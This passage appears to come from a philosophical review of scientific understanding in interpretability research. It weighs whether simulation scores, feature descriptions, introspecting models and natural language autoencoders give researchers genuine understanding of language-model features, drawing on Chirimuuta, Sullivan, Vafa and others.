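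The vision models are the closer parallel to simulation scoring, because they predict a cell's response from an image much as a simulator predicts a feature's activation from a text. A network trained to predict a feature's activations directly, with no description, would be like the convolutional network. The usual simulator is a hybrid, in which an opaque language model applies a description that resembles the old hand-written models.

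Chirimuuta traces the intelligibility of the older models to four qualities. They suggest how neurons might be wired together. Their assumptions about what the neurons do are explicit. They are linear or nearly linear, so it is easy to see how changing the input affects the output. And their builders know the function they compute. The networks lack all four qualities, and Chirimuuta thinks this is for the same reason that they are accurate, because they approximate a function so complicated that no simple formula comes close. Even if someone wrote this function down, it would have too many terms for a scientist to see how changing one would matter.

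Chirimuuta expects this trade-off where a system depends on many factors in complicated ways and researchers want to predict its behaviour outside controlled laboratory conditions, but doesn't claim that it holds throughout science. Features of language models seem to fit this description, since researchers want to predict their activations on ordinary text and not only on sentences written for the test.

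Chirimuuta grants that the networks do well by Hempel's standard, since we can use them to work out what to expect. But they don't help us explain why the neurons compute this function and not another. This counts against the view that the networks have solved the problem and we lack only a feeling of comprehension. Researchers proposed explanations for the older models, for example that adding and subtracting light in this way encodes a scene efficiently, but we can't assess such a proposal for a function we can't interpret.

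### Crook and Kästner's reply

Chirimuuta argues that if a model is hard to understand, it gives us little understanding of the brain. Crook and Kästner reject this inference in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. They agree that complex models are harder to understand than simple ones. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and they may learn more about it from a model that takes a lot of work to interpret than from one they can understand easily.

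Crook and Kästner illustrate this with a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds together two quantities, which may correspond roughly to two of the factors. He understands his model perfectly and can do the sum in his head, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model includes all five factors with different weights. She makes arithmetic mistakes, sometimes mixes up the weights and always forgets the fifth factor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, she understands the system better than Bob does, although she understands her own model less well.

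The same could happen with descriptions of a feature. One researcher might remember the two words "film titles", while another has read a full page, which adds that the feature responds weakly to other text about going to the cinema and hardly at all to titles in capital letters. Even after forgetting some of the details, the second researcher can answer more questions about the feature than the first. The shortest description may therefore not give the most understanding.

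However, the example doesn't show that someone with an oracle understands the system it predicts. Alice knows most of the factors and roughly how much each one matters, and she makes the predictions herself. If she instead typed the five values into a sealed box and read off the answer, she would predict even better, but we would have no reason to credit her with understanding the system.

Crook and Kästner seem to accept this, because they distinguish two reasons why a network is opaque. Training produces a working network without an explanation of it, and the explanation, once found, may not be simple. They think researchers can overcome the first problem by analysing the trained network, and that the second makes understanding laborious but not impossible. Chirimuuta thinks the second problem is enough to make the trade-off permanent. The two sides therefore disagree about how much people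 can learn from a complicated explanation, but they agree that predictions without any explanation don't give people understanding.

Crook and Kästner also point out that scientists rarely rely on a single model. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, some with a mechanism that temporarily changed the strength of connections and some without. Both kinds withstood distractions, but those with the mechanism coped better when connections were lost, and their activity looked more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about memory by comparing networks they had deliberately built to differ, even though no single network was easy to interpret. As Crook and Kästner say, whether this kind of work will usually lead to deeper understanding is an empirical question, and their argument shows only that nothing in principle prevents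 it.

### Whether understanding requires truth

If a false model such as the population vector algorithm gives more understanding than an accurate network, then understanding can't simply be a matter of having true beliefs. Chirimuuta draws this conclusion and takes the non-factive side in the dispute over whether understanding requires true or approximately true beliefs.

Kareem Khalifa defends the factive view in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), and Hubert and Malfatti set out its details in *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023). Khalifa holds that to understand why something happens, someone needs at least an approximately true belief about what explains it. An explanation can be approximately true while leaving a good deal out, as long as some of the factors it mentions make a difference.

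Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and de Regt hold the opposite view. Elgin's example is the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose molecules exert no forces on one another and are either perfect spheres or points with no size. No such gas exists, but physicists use the law to understand how real gases behave. Elgin adds that they don't expect future theories to do without such idealisations. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers go further and argue that even phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance that doesn't exist, gave chemists genuine understanding.

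Hubert and Malfatti answer by separating the content of a theory from what its users come to believe. A physicist who knows that the ideal gas law is an idealisation doesn't believe that molecules have no size, and may end up with only true beliefs about the gas. They make a similar argument about phlogiston. A burning substance gives up some of its electrons to oxygen, so a chemist today can extract a truth from the old claim that something leaves the substance as it burns. This defence works well for the gas law but is less convincing for phlogiston, because only someone who already knows modern chemistry can extract that truth, and the question was whether the theory gave understanding to chemists who didn't.

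The dispute matters for descriptions of features because most of them are slightly false. The description "film titles" is wrong as a complete account of the feature that responded strongly to "Casablanca" and weakly to "popcorn". Khalifa could accept it as approximately true, since being a film title makes a difference to the activation, and could add that someone who also knew about the weak response to "popcorn" would understand the feature better. For Elgin and Potochnik, leaving out the popcorn may be an advantage, because it makes the main pattern easier to see and use. Hubert and Malfatti would ask what the reader believes. A reader who takes "film titles" to cover only the strong responses has a true belief, while one who thinks the feature responds to nothing else has a false one.

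So all of them can allow that "film titles" gives some understanding. They disagree more sharply about "names of ingredients", at least while the only texts available are recipes with dashed lists. On those texts the description is easy to use and always right, so it seems to meet de Regt's conditions. Khalifa would say that it explains nothing, because the dash activates the feature, not the ingredient. The factive view seems more plausible in this case, because a researcher who later discovered the dash would probably say that they had misunderstood the feature, not that they had understood it until they saw the list of kitchen tools.

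This also suggests a factive reading of Chirimuuta's main example. Someone who knows that the population vector algorithm is only a rough guide can use it to learn that certain neurons tend to fire more for downward movements, which may well be true even though the cosine curve is not exactly right. If the understanding comes from such truths, the older decoders show that people can find a simple, partial truth more useful than an accurate function they can't read, not that falsehoods give understanding.

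### Conditions that ideal understanding may not need

Hubert and Malfatti's larger aim is to describe ideal understanding, the highest degree that anyone could reach. They argue that it has at least five conditions. The person's theory must represent the phenomenon accurately enough, be intelligible to the person, and fit with the rest of what the person thinks. The person must also be able to extract enough truths from the theory and have good grounds for endorsing it. An oracle's owner may have excellent grounds for trusting the oracle, but has no theory that could meet the other conditions.

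Hubert and Malfatti also reject three popular candidates for further conditions, the first of which is grasping. Many philosophers say that to understand something is to grasp it, not merely to assent to a list of truths about it. Hubert and Malfatti reply that if grasping is a feeling, it matters little to a theory of understanding, and if it is an ability to use information in reasoning and action, the intelligibility condition already covers it. On this view, de Regt and Dieks's complaint that the oracle's owner cannot grasp how the predictions arise is best read as a complaint about what the owner cannot do.

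They also reject novel prediction, which they define as successfully predicting something informative and unlikely in advance. They imagine that physicists find a theory with 23 fundamental constants that meets all five conditions and makes many novel predictions. A thousand years later, other physicists replace it with a theory that has only three constants and makes the same predictions. The new theory predicts nothing new, but it would be odd to deny that it gives better understanding.

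This case matters for simulation scores because two descriptions of a feature that led to identical predictions on every text would get identical scores, even if one listed 23 separate conditions and the other was a three-word phrase. The scores would not reflect any difference in how well the descriptions helped people understand the feature. Hubert and Malfatti still expect people who understand a phenomenon to be able to predict when it will occur and to influence it. People would not believe someone who claimed to understand climate change but predicted that temperatures would soon fall. Successful predictions matter mainly because they give people good reason to endorse a theory.

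The last candidate is transparency, the idea that people who understand something always know that they do. Linda Zagzebski holds that it is impossible to understand something without being aware of it. Hubert and Malfatti disagree, citing research on illusions of understanding, in which people believe they can explain how something works and then discover that they can't. They add that people might reach ideal understanding and still think there was more to do. If they are right, the satisfaction of reading "film titles" and seeing it fit the examples is poor evidence that a researcher understands the feature. De Regt's account doesn't depend on awareness either. According to the Brain Inspired podcast page *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, this is one reason he and his colleagues have been able to consider a common benchmark of understanding for people and machines.

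### A transformer that predicts orbits

So far the predictor has been a device that someone consults. But perhaps a network that predicts well enough must have discovered the principles behind what it predicts, and someone could extract that understanding from its internal workings. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would arrive at Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler's predictions were very accurate, but they relied on geometric patterns, such as the elliptical shape of the orbits. Newton's law later explained those patterns and also applied to much else.

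They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded each one as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of a small GPT-2, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

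The team then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) for a new task, outputting the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Newton's law gives this force from the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them, so a network that already relied on those quantities should have needed few examples. The team supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network predicted the rest badly.

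They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems. In the formulas below, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
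|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Symbolic regression returns some formula even for numbers that follow no simple rule, so none of the five should be read as the network's theory of gravity. The differences between them are more informative, because the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions.

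Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the team fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network seems to have represented little more of the board than it needed to propose legal moves.

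These results show that near-perfect prediction on one task doesn't guarantee that a predictor relies on the principles that generate the data, but not that transformers can't learn such principles. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original team encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were adjacent. It never learned this precisely, so it lacked the accurate positions it needed to work out distances or forces.

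Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to them during training, so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. What the networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they were given. When a network received the previous 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal state, but the force less precisely. When it received only the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The 100-position network, which resembled Kepler, also predicted future positions more accurately than the two-position network, which resembled Newton, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the network with the weaker trace of Newton's law.

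This is some evidence that the networks had learned different things, although only an intervention could confirm that they used those quantities. The Keplerian network also contains something worth understanding, which is that planets move in ellipses. That idea is intelligible by de Regt's criterion, and a person who learned it could say a good deal about a newly discovered planet without calculating anything.

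The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that a transformer might accurately predict the firing of neurons in the motor cortex without anyone learning what the circuit computes. A simulator could likewise predict a feature's activations without anyone learning what the feature computes. Researchers could check for this using Vafa and colleagues' approach, by giving the simulator a different task that depends on the same knowledge, such as choosing the smallest edit to a text that would silence the feature. A simulator that had only picked up on typical examples would probably do worse at this than at predicting activations.

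Neither team tested people, so none of this settles what someone using the predictor understands. A physicist who already knows Newton's law could explain every position the transformer predicted. A student with the same network but no physics would know only where the planets were going to be, unless they looked for the law behind the pattern, as Newton did.

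## Who understands when a language model makes the predictions

Suppose a language model is given the description "film titles" and uses it to predict a feature's activations on new text, with a simulation score of 0.9. The model's owner has seen only the score, and a colleague has read only the description. Their laboratory lists the feature as understood. Who understands the feature?

The understanding could belong to the simulator, the colleague who read the description, the owner, or all three together. The simulator can produce the predictions, but only the colleague could explain what the feature responds to, and only the owner could say how accurate the predictions are.

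### The simulator

The simplest argument that the simulator understands is based only on what it can do. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, say that a model functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. Conscious understanding also requires subjective experience. They don't choose between the two definitions, but argue that people who disagree about whether language models understand often mean different things by the word. They imagine Z, a chatbot that excels on every possible test of language but seems to experience nothing. Anyone who thinks Z understands is using a functional definition.

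By that definition, the simulator understands its task if a person who had studied the feature could not predict the activations any better. But the task is only to assign numbers to tokens. Someone who understands the feature should also be able to say which change to a text would stop it from activating, or whether it would activate on the title of a play. Those are separate tasks, and a simulation score doesn't show that the simulator can do them.

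Some people would object that Z's performance isn't enough, because Z might rely on accidental correlations or an enormous table of answers. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z passes every possible test. A chatbot that relied on either method would fail some test, because accidental correlations don't hold in every case and a finite memory can't store the unlimited number of sentences that a language allows. This reply doesn't apply to the simulator, which has passed one finite test. If every film title in the test text happened to be in quotation marks, a simulator could score well by detecting only quotation marks, so it still matters how a real simulator arrives at its predictions.

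Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, judge understanding by a model's internal structure. They distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge.
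- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects such features into facts, and may keep track of how things change.
- **Principled understanding:** the model replaces a stock of memorised facts with a rule that generates them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had come to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn. It combined the rotations $x$ and $y$ using rules from trigonometry such as

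$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

A rotation of 126 steps ends in the same place as one of 13 steps, so the network gets the remainder without a separate calculation. A table of sums could give the same answers without containing any such rule.

By this standard, the simulator may well have conceptual and state-of-the-world understanding of films. When it predicts a high activation at "Casablanca", it probably uses its own feature for films and a stored fact that *Casablanca* is one. But the laboratory wants to understand a feature in another network, and the simulator's only information about that feature may be the two words in its prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a similar problem with models that turn activation vectors into text. Their descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the describing model more than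 knowledge stored in the target network.

To understand the feature itself, the simulator would need some internal representation of how the feature behaves. Beckmann and Queloz describe another Othello study that found evidence of an internal representation of the board in a network that had seen only lists of moves. Researchers trained 64 simple classifiers, one for each square, to read the board from the network's internal state. The classifiers were almost always right, and when the researchers edited the represented board, the network chose moves that fitted the edited position. Such representations may be incomplete, since Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks often reconstructed the board wrongly. Still, researchers could look for a similar representation in a simulator, such as an internal state recording that the feature ignores titles in capital letters, and check whether editing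 it changes the predictions.

Beckmann and Queloz report that language models usually solve a problem by combining many partial methods. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 estimates that the sum is about 92 and separately works out that the last digit is 5, which together give 95. A simulator might likewise combine hundreds of rules of thumb about capital letters, nearby actors' names and words like "starring". Many philosophers think that deep understanding rests on few principles, but Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people need simplicity because their working memory is small, and that machines may not need it. This is a fair point about machines, but it also means that a simulator could understand a feature without helping the person who reads the label "film titles" to understand it.

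### Networks that explain their own features

If the simulator has information about films but not about the feature, the network that contains the feature might do better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) test whether a model trained to explain its own internal computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They call this the privileged access hypothesis.

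They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model whose sparse autoencoder features already had descriptions. They trained an explaining model to write a feature's description when given the feature's direction in place of a token. They then tested it on features held back from training and on whole activation vectors, which it had not been trained on. A language model judged how closely each new description matched the existing one, and a simulator scored the new descriptions in the usual way.

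| Explaining model | Match with existing description | Simulation score, new features | Simulation score, whole activation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

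The target explained itself better than Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, and better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did just as well as the target. Llama-3.1-70B also improved a great deal when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activation vectors and the target's. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal states, not from being the same network. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of interventions on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54% of the time. Since the two are unrelated, this comparison can't show whether a close relative of Qwen3-8B would have matched it.

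Studies of models' behaviour, rather than their features, disagree about whether a model can predict or explain itself better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even when those models were stronger.

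Even clear evidence of privileged access wouldn't settle who understands the feature. If the network containing the "film titles" feature acted as its own simulator, it could copy the feature's activation on "Casablanca" to its output. It would then score perfectly by reporting the activation, as a thermometer reports temperature, without understanding the feature.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires a model to have privileged access to its own states and to represent them as states, instead of merely being affected by them. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some total size, which might detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything. They also re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, models predicted labels that researchers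 had derived from the models' own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well. In the other, models reported when researchers had tampered with their activations, but they often gave the same report when a prompt had merely pushed them towards a topic.

A model that starts as a copy of its target can still give false explanations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that both halves of a natural language autoencoder begin as copies of the network they describe, yet its explanations still include specific false claims about the text, stated as fact. Further training does not make these errors rarer.

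### The reader and the owner

The two people in the laboratory don't need to understand the simulator to learn something from it. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated whether a computer moves the counters or a person does it by hand, as Schelling did with coins on a checkerboard.

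The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, which makes it a how-possibly explanation. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers also need evidence that its residents act on such preferences. Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence "link uncertainty", because it concerns the link between the model and its target. Sullivan's main claim is that link uncertainty, not the opacity of neural networks, chiefly prevents people from using them to understand phenomena.

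Sullivan supports this by comparing three equally opaque networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second, Deep Patient, predicts illnesses from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. It therefore gives less understanding of why people fall ill. The third used photographs from dating websites to predict which of two men had described himself as gay, and was right 91% of the time. Its makers thought this supported a theory about hormones before birth, but the network may have relied on grooming and how the men posed. Sullivan concludes that, despite its accuracy, it gives no understanding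 of the origins of sexual orientation.

In interpretability research, the model is the simulator with its description, and the target is a feature in another network. If Sullivan is right, researchers need evidence that the feature depends on what the description mentions, but they don't need to know how the simulator works inside. This evidence is much easier to get than it is in medicine, because a researcher can replace *Casablanca* with the title of a song, run the target network again and read the activation.

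The owner, however, has evidence but no claim about the feature for it to support. The score shows that some description allows some model to predict the feature, but the owner couldn't say whether the feature responds to fish or to full stops. Sullivan allows that a predictive model can at least show how prediction is possible. Critics answer that this concerns prediction rather than the thing predicted, and they seem to be right in the owner's case. The owner is hardly better off than someone with an oracle. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap". A better simulator would only widen that gap for the owner.

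The reader has a description of the feature but no evidence for it. If the feature does respond to film titles, the reader knows something important about it, but can't tell whether the description is one of the many poor ones that language models write. Learning the score would help the reader by giving them a reason to believe the description. Learning the description would help the owner even more, because the owner could then say something about the feature for the first time.

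Sullivan's critics also object more generally that evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon it models can't be separated so neatly from understanding the model. Sullivan compares a network's hidden workings to how a climate model's computer calculates factorials, which climate scientists can safely ignore. The critics reply that nobody can state the function a trained network computes, as they could for a factorial. If people don't know what a network relies on, they can't tell whether it succeeds for the right reasons or will keep succeeding on new data.

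Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* describes a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die but rated people with asthma as low risk. They were at low risk only because hospitals already gave them special treatment, so a doctor who used the network to plan treatment could have made a serious mistake. Researchers who discover something like this reduce link uncertainty because they learn what the network relies on.

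The objection also has some force in the laboratory. The reader takes the score as support for the description "film titles" in its ordinary sense. The score provides that support only if the simulator applied the description in that sense, and simulators don't always do so. The reader therefore needs to know at least this much about how the simulator works. Sullivan can accept this, because the same reply to critics says that how much people must know about a model depends on what they want to understand, which may be the model itself. The reply also recommends checks that don't require looking inside a model, such as comparing several models. Researchers could give the description to a different simulator, or to a person, and see whether the predictions agree.

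Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan overstates how much machine learning models explain and misidentifies what is missing. These models show that one thing carries information about another. People usually don't know the causal mechanism behind that relationship, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. Jensen proposes treating such models as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern supported by observation without specifying its mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives a reason accurate prediction doesn't remove this uncertainty. When data have many variables that stand in for the real causes, many incompatible mechanisms fit the observations about equally well.

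Jensen's account fits the reader well. After learning the score and seeing a few experiments with edited texts, the reader can be confident that film titles activate the feature. The reader still won't know how the network recognises a title, and more experiments of the same kind won't reveal it. But researchers can examine and change every part of a neural network, which they can't do with a patient. Uncertainty about a feature's mechanism is therefore a reason for further work, not a fixed limit on what the reader could understand.

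### The people and the machine together

Perhaps the laboratory as a whole understands the feature, rather than any one person in it. The laboratory has a description of the feature, evidence for that description and a language model that can apply it to millions of texts. A single researcher with all three would understand the feature well enough for many purposes.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) draws on a survey of dozens of scientists to describe three roles that a machine can play in understanding. As a computational microscope, it shows people things that experiments can't yet reveal. Simulations of the coronavirus spike protein, for instance, uncovered new functions of the sugars attached to it. As a resource of inspiration, it produces surprises that people turn into ideas. For example, a computer search found that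 ammonia under high pressure could form alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. Scientists recognised this as a kind of spontaneous ionisation, familiar from acid-base chemistry, and could then apply the idea to other materials without running the simulation. As an agent of understanding, the machine itself generalises from what it finds and applies the result elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues found no example of this third role, although a survey from 2022 is weak evidence about today's models.

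The simulator isn't much of a microscope, because researchers can already read the feature's exact activations from the target network. Its predictions are useful mainly for checking the description. The model that wrote the description is more like a resource of inspiration, since it proposed an idea, "film titles", that a person could take up and use. When machines play either role, people do the understanding, so if nobody takes up the idea, it remains only a suggestion.

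Groups can sometimes understand what no member understands completely. Probably no engineer understands every part of an airliner, but someone understands each part, and the engineers can question one another. The laboratory has no such arrangement. Suppose the simulator predicts a strong response to the marine biologist's notes on shark jaws, and the feature turns out to be inactive. The owner sees the score fall but doesn't know why. The reader could recognise the confusion with the film, but never hears about the error.

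For the group to count as understanding the feature, at least one person should be able to bring the group's parts together. That person must be able to use the description to say roughly what the feature will do, recognise which errors the description makes likely, and know how strong the evidence for it is. They don't have to predict as accurately as the simulator, just as an engineer who understands a bridge may leave the arithmetic to a computer.

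Someone might object that this requirement is biased towards people, since a group whose simulator could do all these things would include a member that understood the feature, even if that member wasn't human. That seems right, but the people in the laboratory still couldn't say they understood it themselves unless the simulator could explain it to them. In a test that Krenn and colleagues build around this idea, a machine or a person teaches a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the teacher has scientific understanding.

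Krenn and colleagues also claim that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it to people. Beckmann and Queloz's work gives a reason to doubt this, because an explanation of thousands of small rules might be too long for anyone to learn. The test may also be too easy to pass, because Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the machine's explanation is true. A simulator could teach a student the mistaken description "names of ingredients", and both could answer the referee fluently.

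### What each candidate could do alone

A practical way to compare the candidates is to take away the others and see what each can still do.

Without the simulator and the reader, the owner has only the number 0.9 and would have to guess which of two new texts will activate the feature more.

The reader could attempt the same question immediately. A harder test would be to name a text on which the description gives no clear answer, and to say what result would show that the description was wrong. A reader who can do this, and whose answers match the target network's behavior, understands what the feature responds to. To show that they understand how the feature works, the reader would also have to predict what happens when researchers change an earlier part of the network.

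To test the simulator's own understanding, researchers should remove the description as well as the people, since the description came from elsewhere. They could give the simulator some texts with the feature's activations and ask it to find the pattern, then to predict the feature's response to the title of an invented film, where stored facts about real films won't help. They could also give it a false description alongside activations that contradict it, and see whether it corrects the description. On a functional definition, success at all of this would be good evidence that the simulator understands the feature. Under Beckmann and Queloz's approach, researchers would also look for an internal representation that the simulator uses for all these tasks.

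The group can't be tested by removing anyone else, so the test is to replace one of its members. Someone could secretly swap the simulator for one that predicts a response to every capitalised word. If the people understand the feature, they should notice that the new predictions don't fit the explanation "film titles" and be able to identify the texts that show this. If they only pass on the score, they will report a lower one, or the same one if the only capitalised words in the test text are film titles.

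## When a simulator succeeds without the description's plain meaning

A simulator can score well without applying its description in the ordinary sense of the words. It might have made the same predictions without the description, because the test text gave it enough information. It might also have used a false description as a clue and still predicted the activations correctly. Experiments published in 2026 found versions of both problems, but they tested larger targets than single features. In some, language models predicted the outputs of whole classifiers, and in others they reconstructed whole activation vectors.

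### Predicting a classifier without an explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help language models predict the decisions of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. A good explanation should raise simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the classifier's decisions. The observers were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters.

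Each run used 40 texts. In the conditions that gave the simulator the most information, it saw 20 of them with the classifier's decisions and an explanation. The explanation might list concepts the classifier used internally, mark the words that had influenced it, or justify its decision in prose. The simulator then predicted the classifier's decisions on the other 20 texts, which came without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier had got half of them right and half wrong. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct answer would therefore agree with it only about half the time.

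In the barest condition, the simulators received only the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's decisions. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If a simulator predicts a share $c$ of the classifier's correct decisions and a share $e$ of its mistakes, its score is

$$s = \frac{c + e}{2}$$

Since $c$ can't be more than 1, a score of 0.7 requires $e$ to be at least 0.4. The simulators therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even though they had no information about the classifier. Presumably both made mistakes on the same ambiguous texts, such as a biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon.

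Explanations added little to this. For three of the four simulators, explanations that listed concepts typically raised the score by one to three points out of 100. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations than without them. Poché and colleagues also compared the simulators' individual predictions across conditions and found that between 77% and 90% were the same.

The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the simulators' average score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept relevant to dentists as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and marked it as evidence against the dentist label. A sparse autoencoder produced "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and marked it as evidence for the label. A person would learn much more from the second list, but the average score was 0.712 with either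 method.

The most likely reason is that the simulators were classifying the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. On film reviews, simulators that had only the class names gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. With or without explanations, simulators matched the classifier on only about half the reviews. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's decisions, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the simulators never used the explanations, and larger models might use them better.

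Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names, an obvious remedy, creates a different shortcut. When "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", the simulator has to learn what the label means, and an explanation can raise its score just by supplying the name. To test this, they wrote explanations that only linked each hidden label to its real name, for example by giving "surgeon" as the concept behind Class_0. These contain no information about how the classifier works, but they beat every other method, scoring 0.138 higher on average than no explanation. When the class names were visible, the same explanations scored only 0.002 higher than none, which shows that their advantage came from translating the labels.

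A simulator that predicts a feature's activations is less able to use the first shortcut. A language model can work out a film review's sentiment for itself, but it can't tell from a text alone whether an unnamed feature responds to films or to full stops. Still, the excerpts that strongly activate a feature often contain one conspicuous word, and a simulator that gave that word the highest number might do fairly well with almost any description. The second shortcut applies more directly. If a description lists examples, such as "*Casablanca*, *Jaws*, *Titanic*", and the test text mentions the same films, the simulator can score well by matching the words.

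### How a natural language autoencoder works

In the experiments with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the predicting model does depend on the text, because it receives nothing else. Anthropic's team introduced the method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it handles one activation vector:

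1. The researchers run a text through the model they want to study, called the target, and record the activation vector $h$ at one token. They usually choose a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and they rescale $h$ to length 1.
2. A second model, the verbalizer, turns $h$ into text. It starts as a copy of the target and receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is only a placeholder, and the researchers replace the numbers that would normally represent it with $h$. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$, usually four or five short passages.
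3. A third model, the reconstructor, turns $z$ back into a vector. It is a copy of the target that stops at the layer from which $h$ came. It reads the explanation but never sees $h$ or the original text, and it outputs an estimate $R(z)$.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the original vector and the estimate, over many vectors and over the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them:

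$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

To make this number easier to interpret, researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They divide the loss by the error they would make if they guessed the average vector $\bar h$ every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and one only as good as guessing the average has an FVE of 0.

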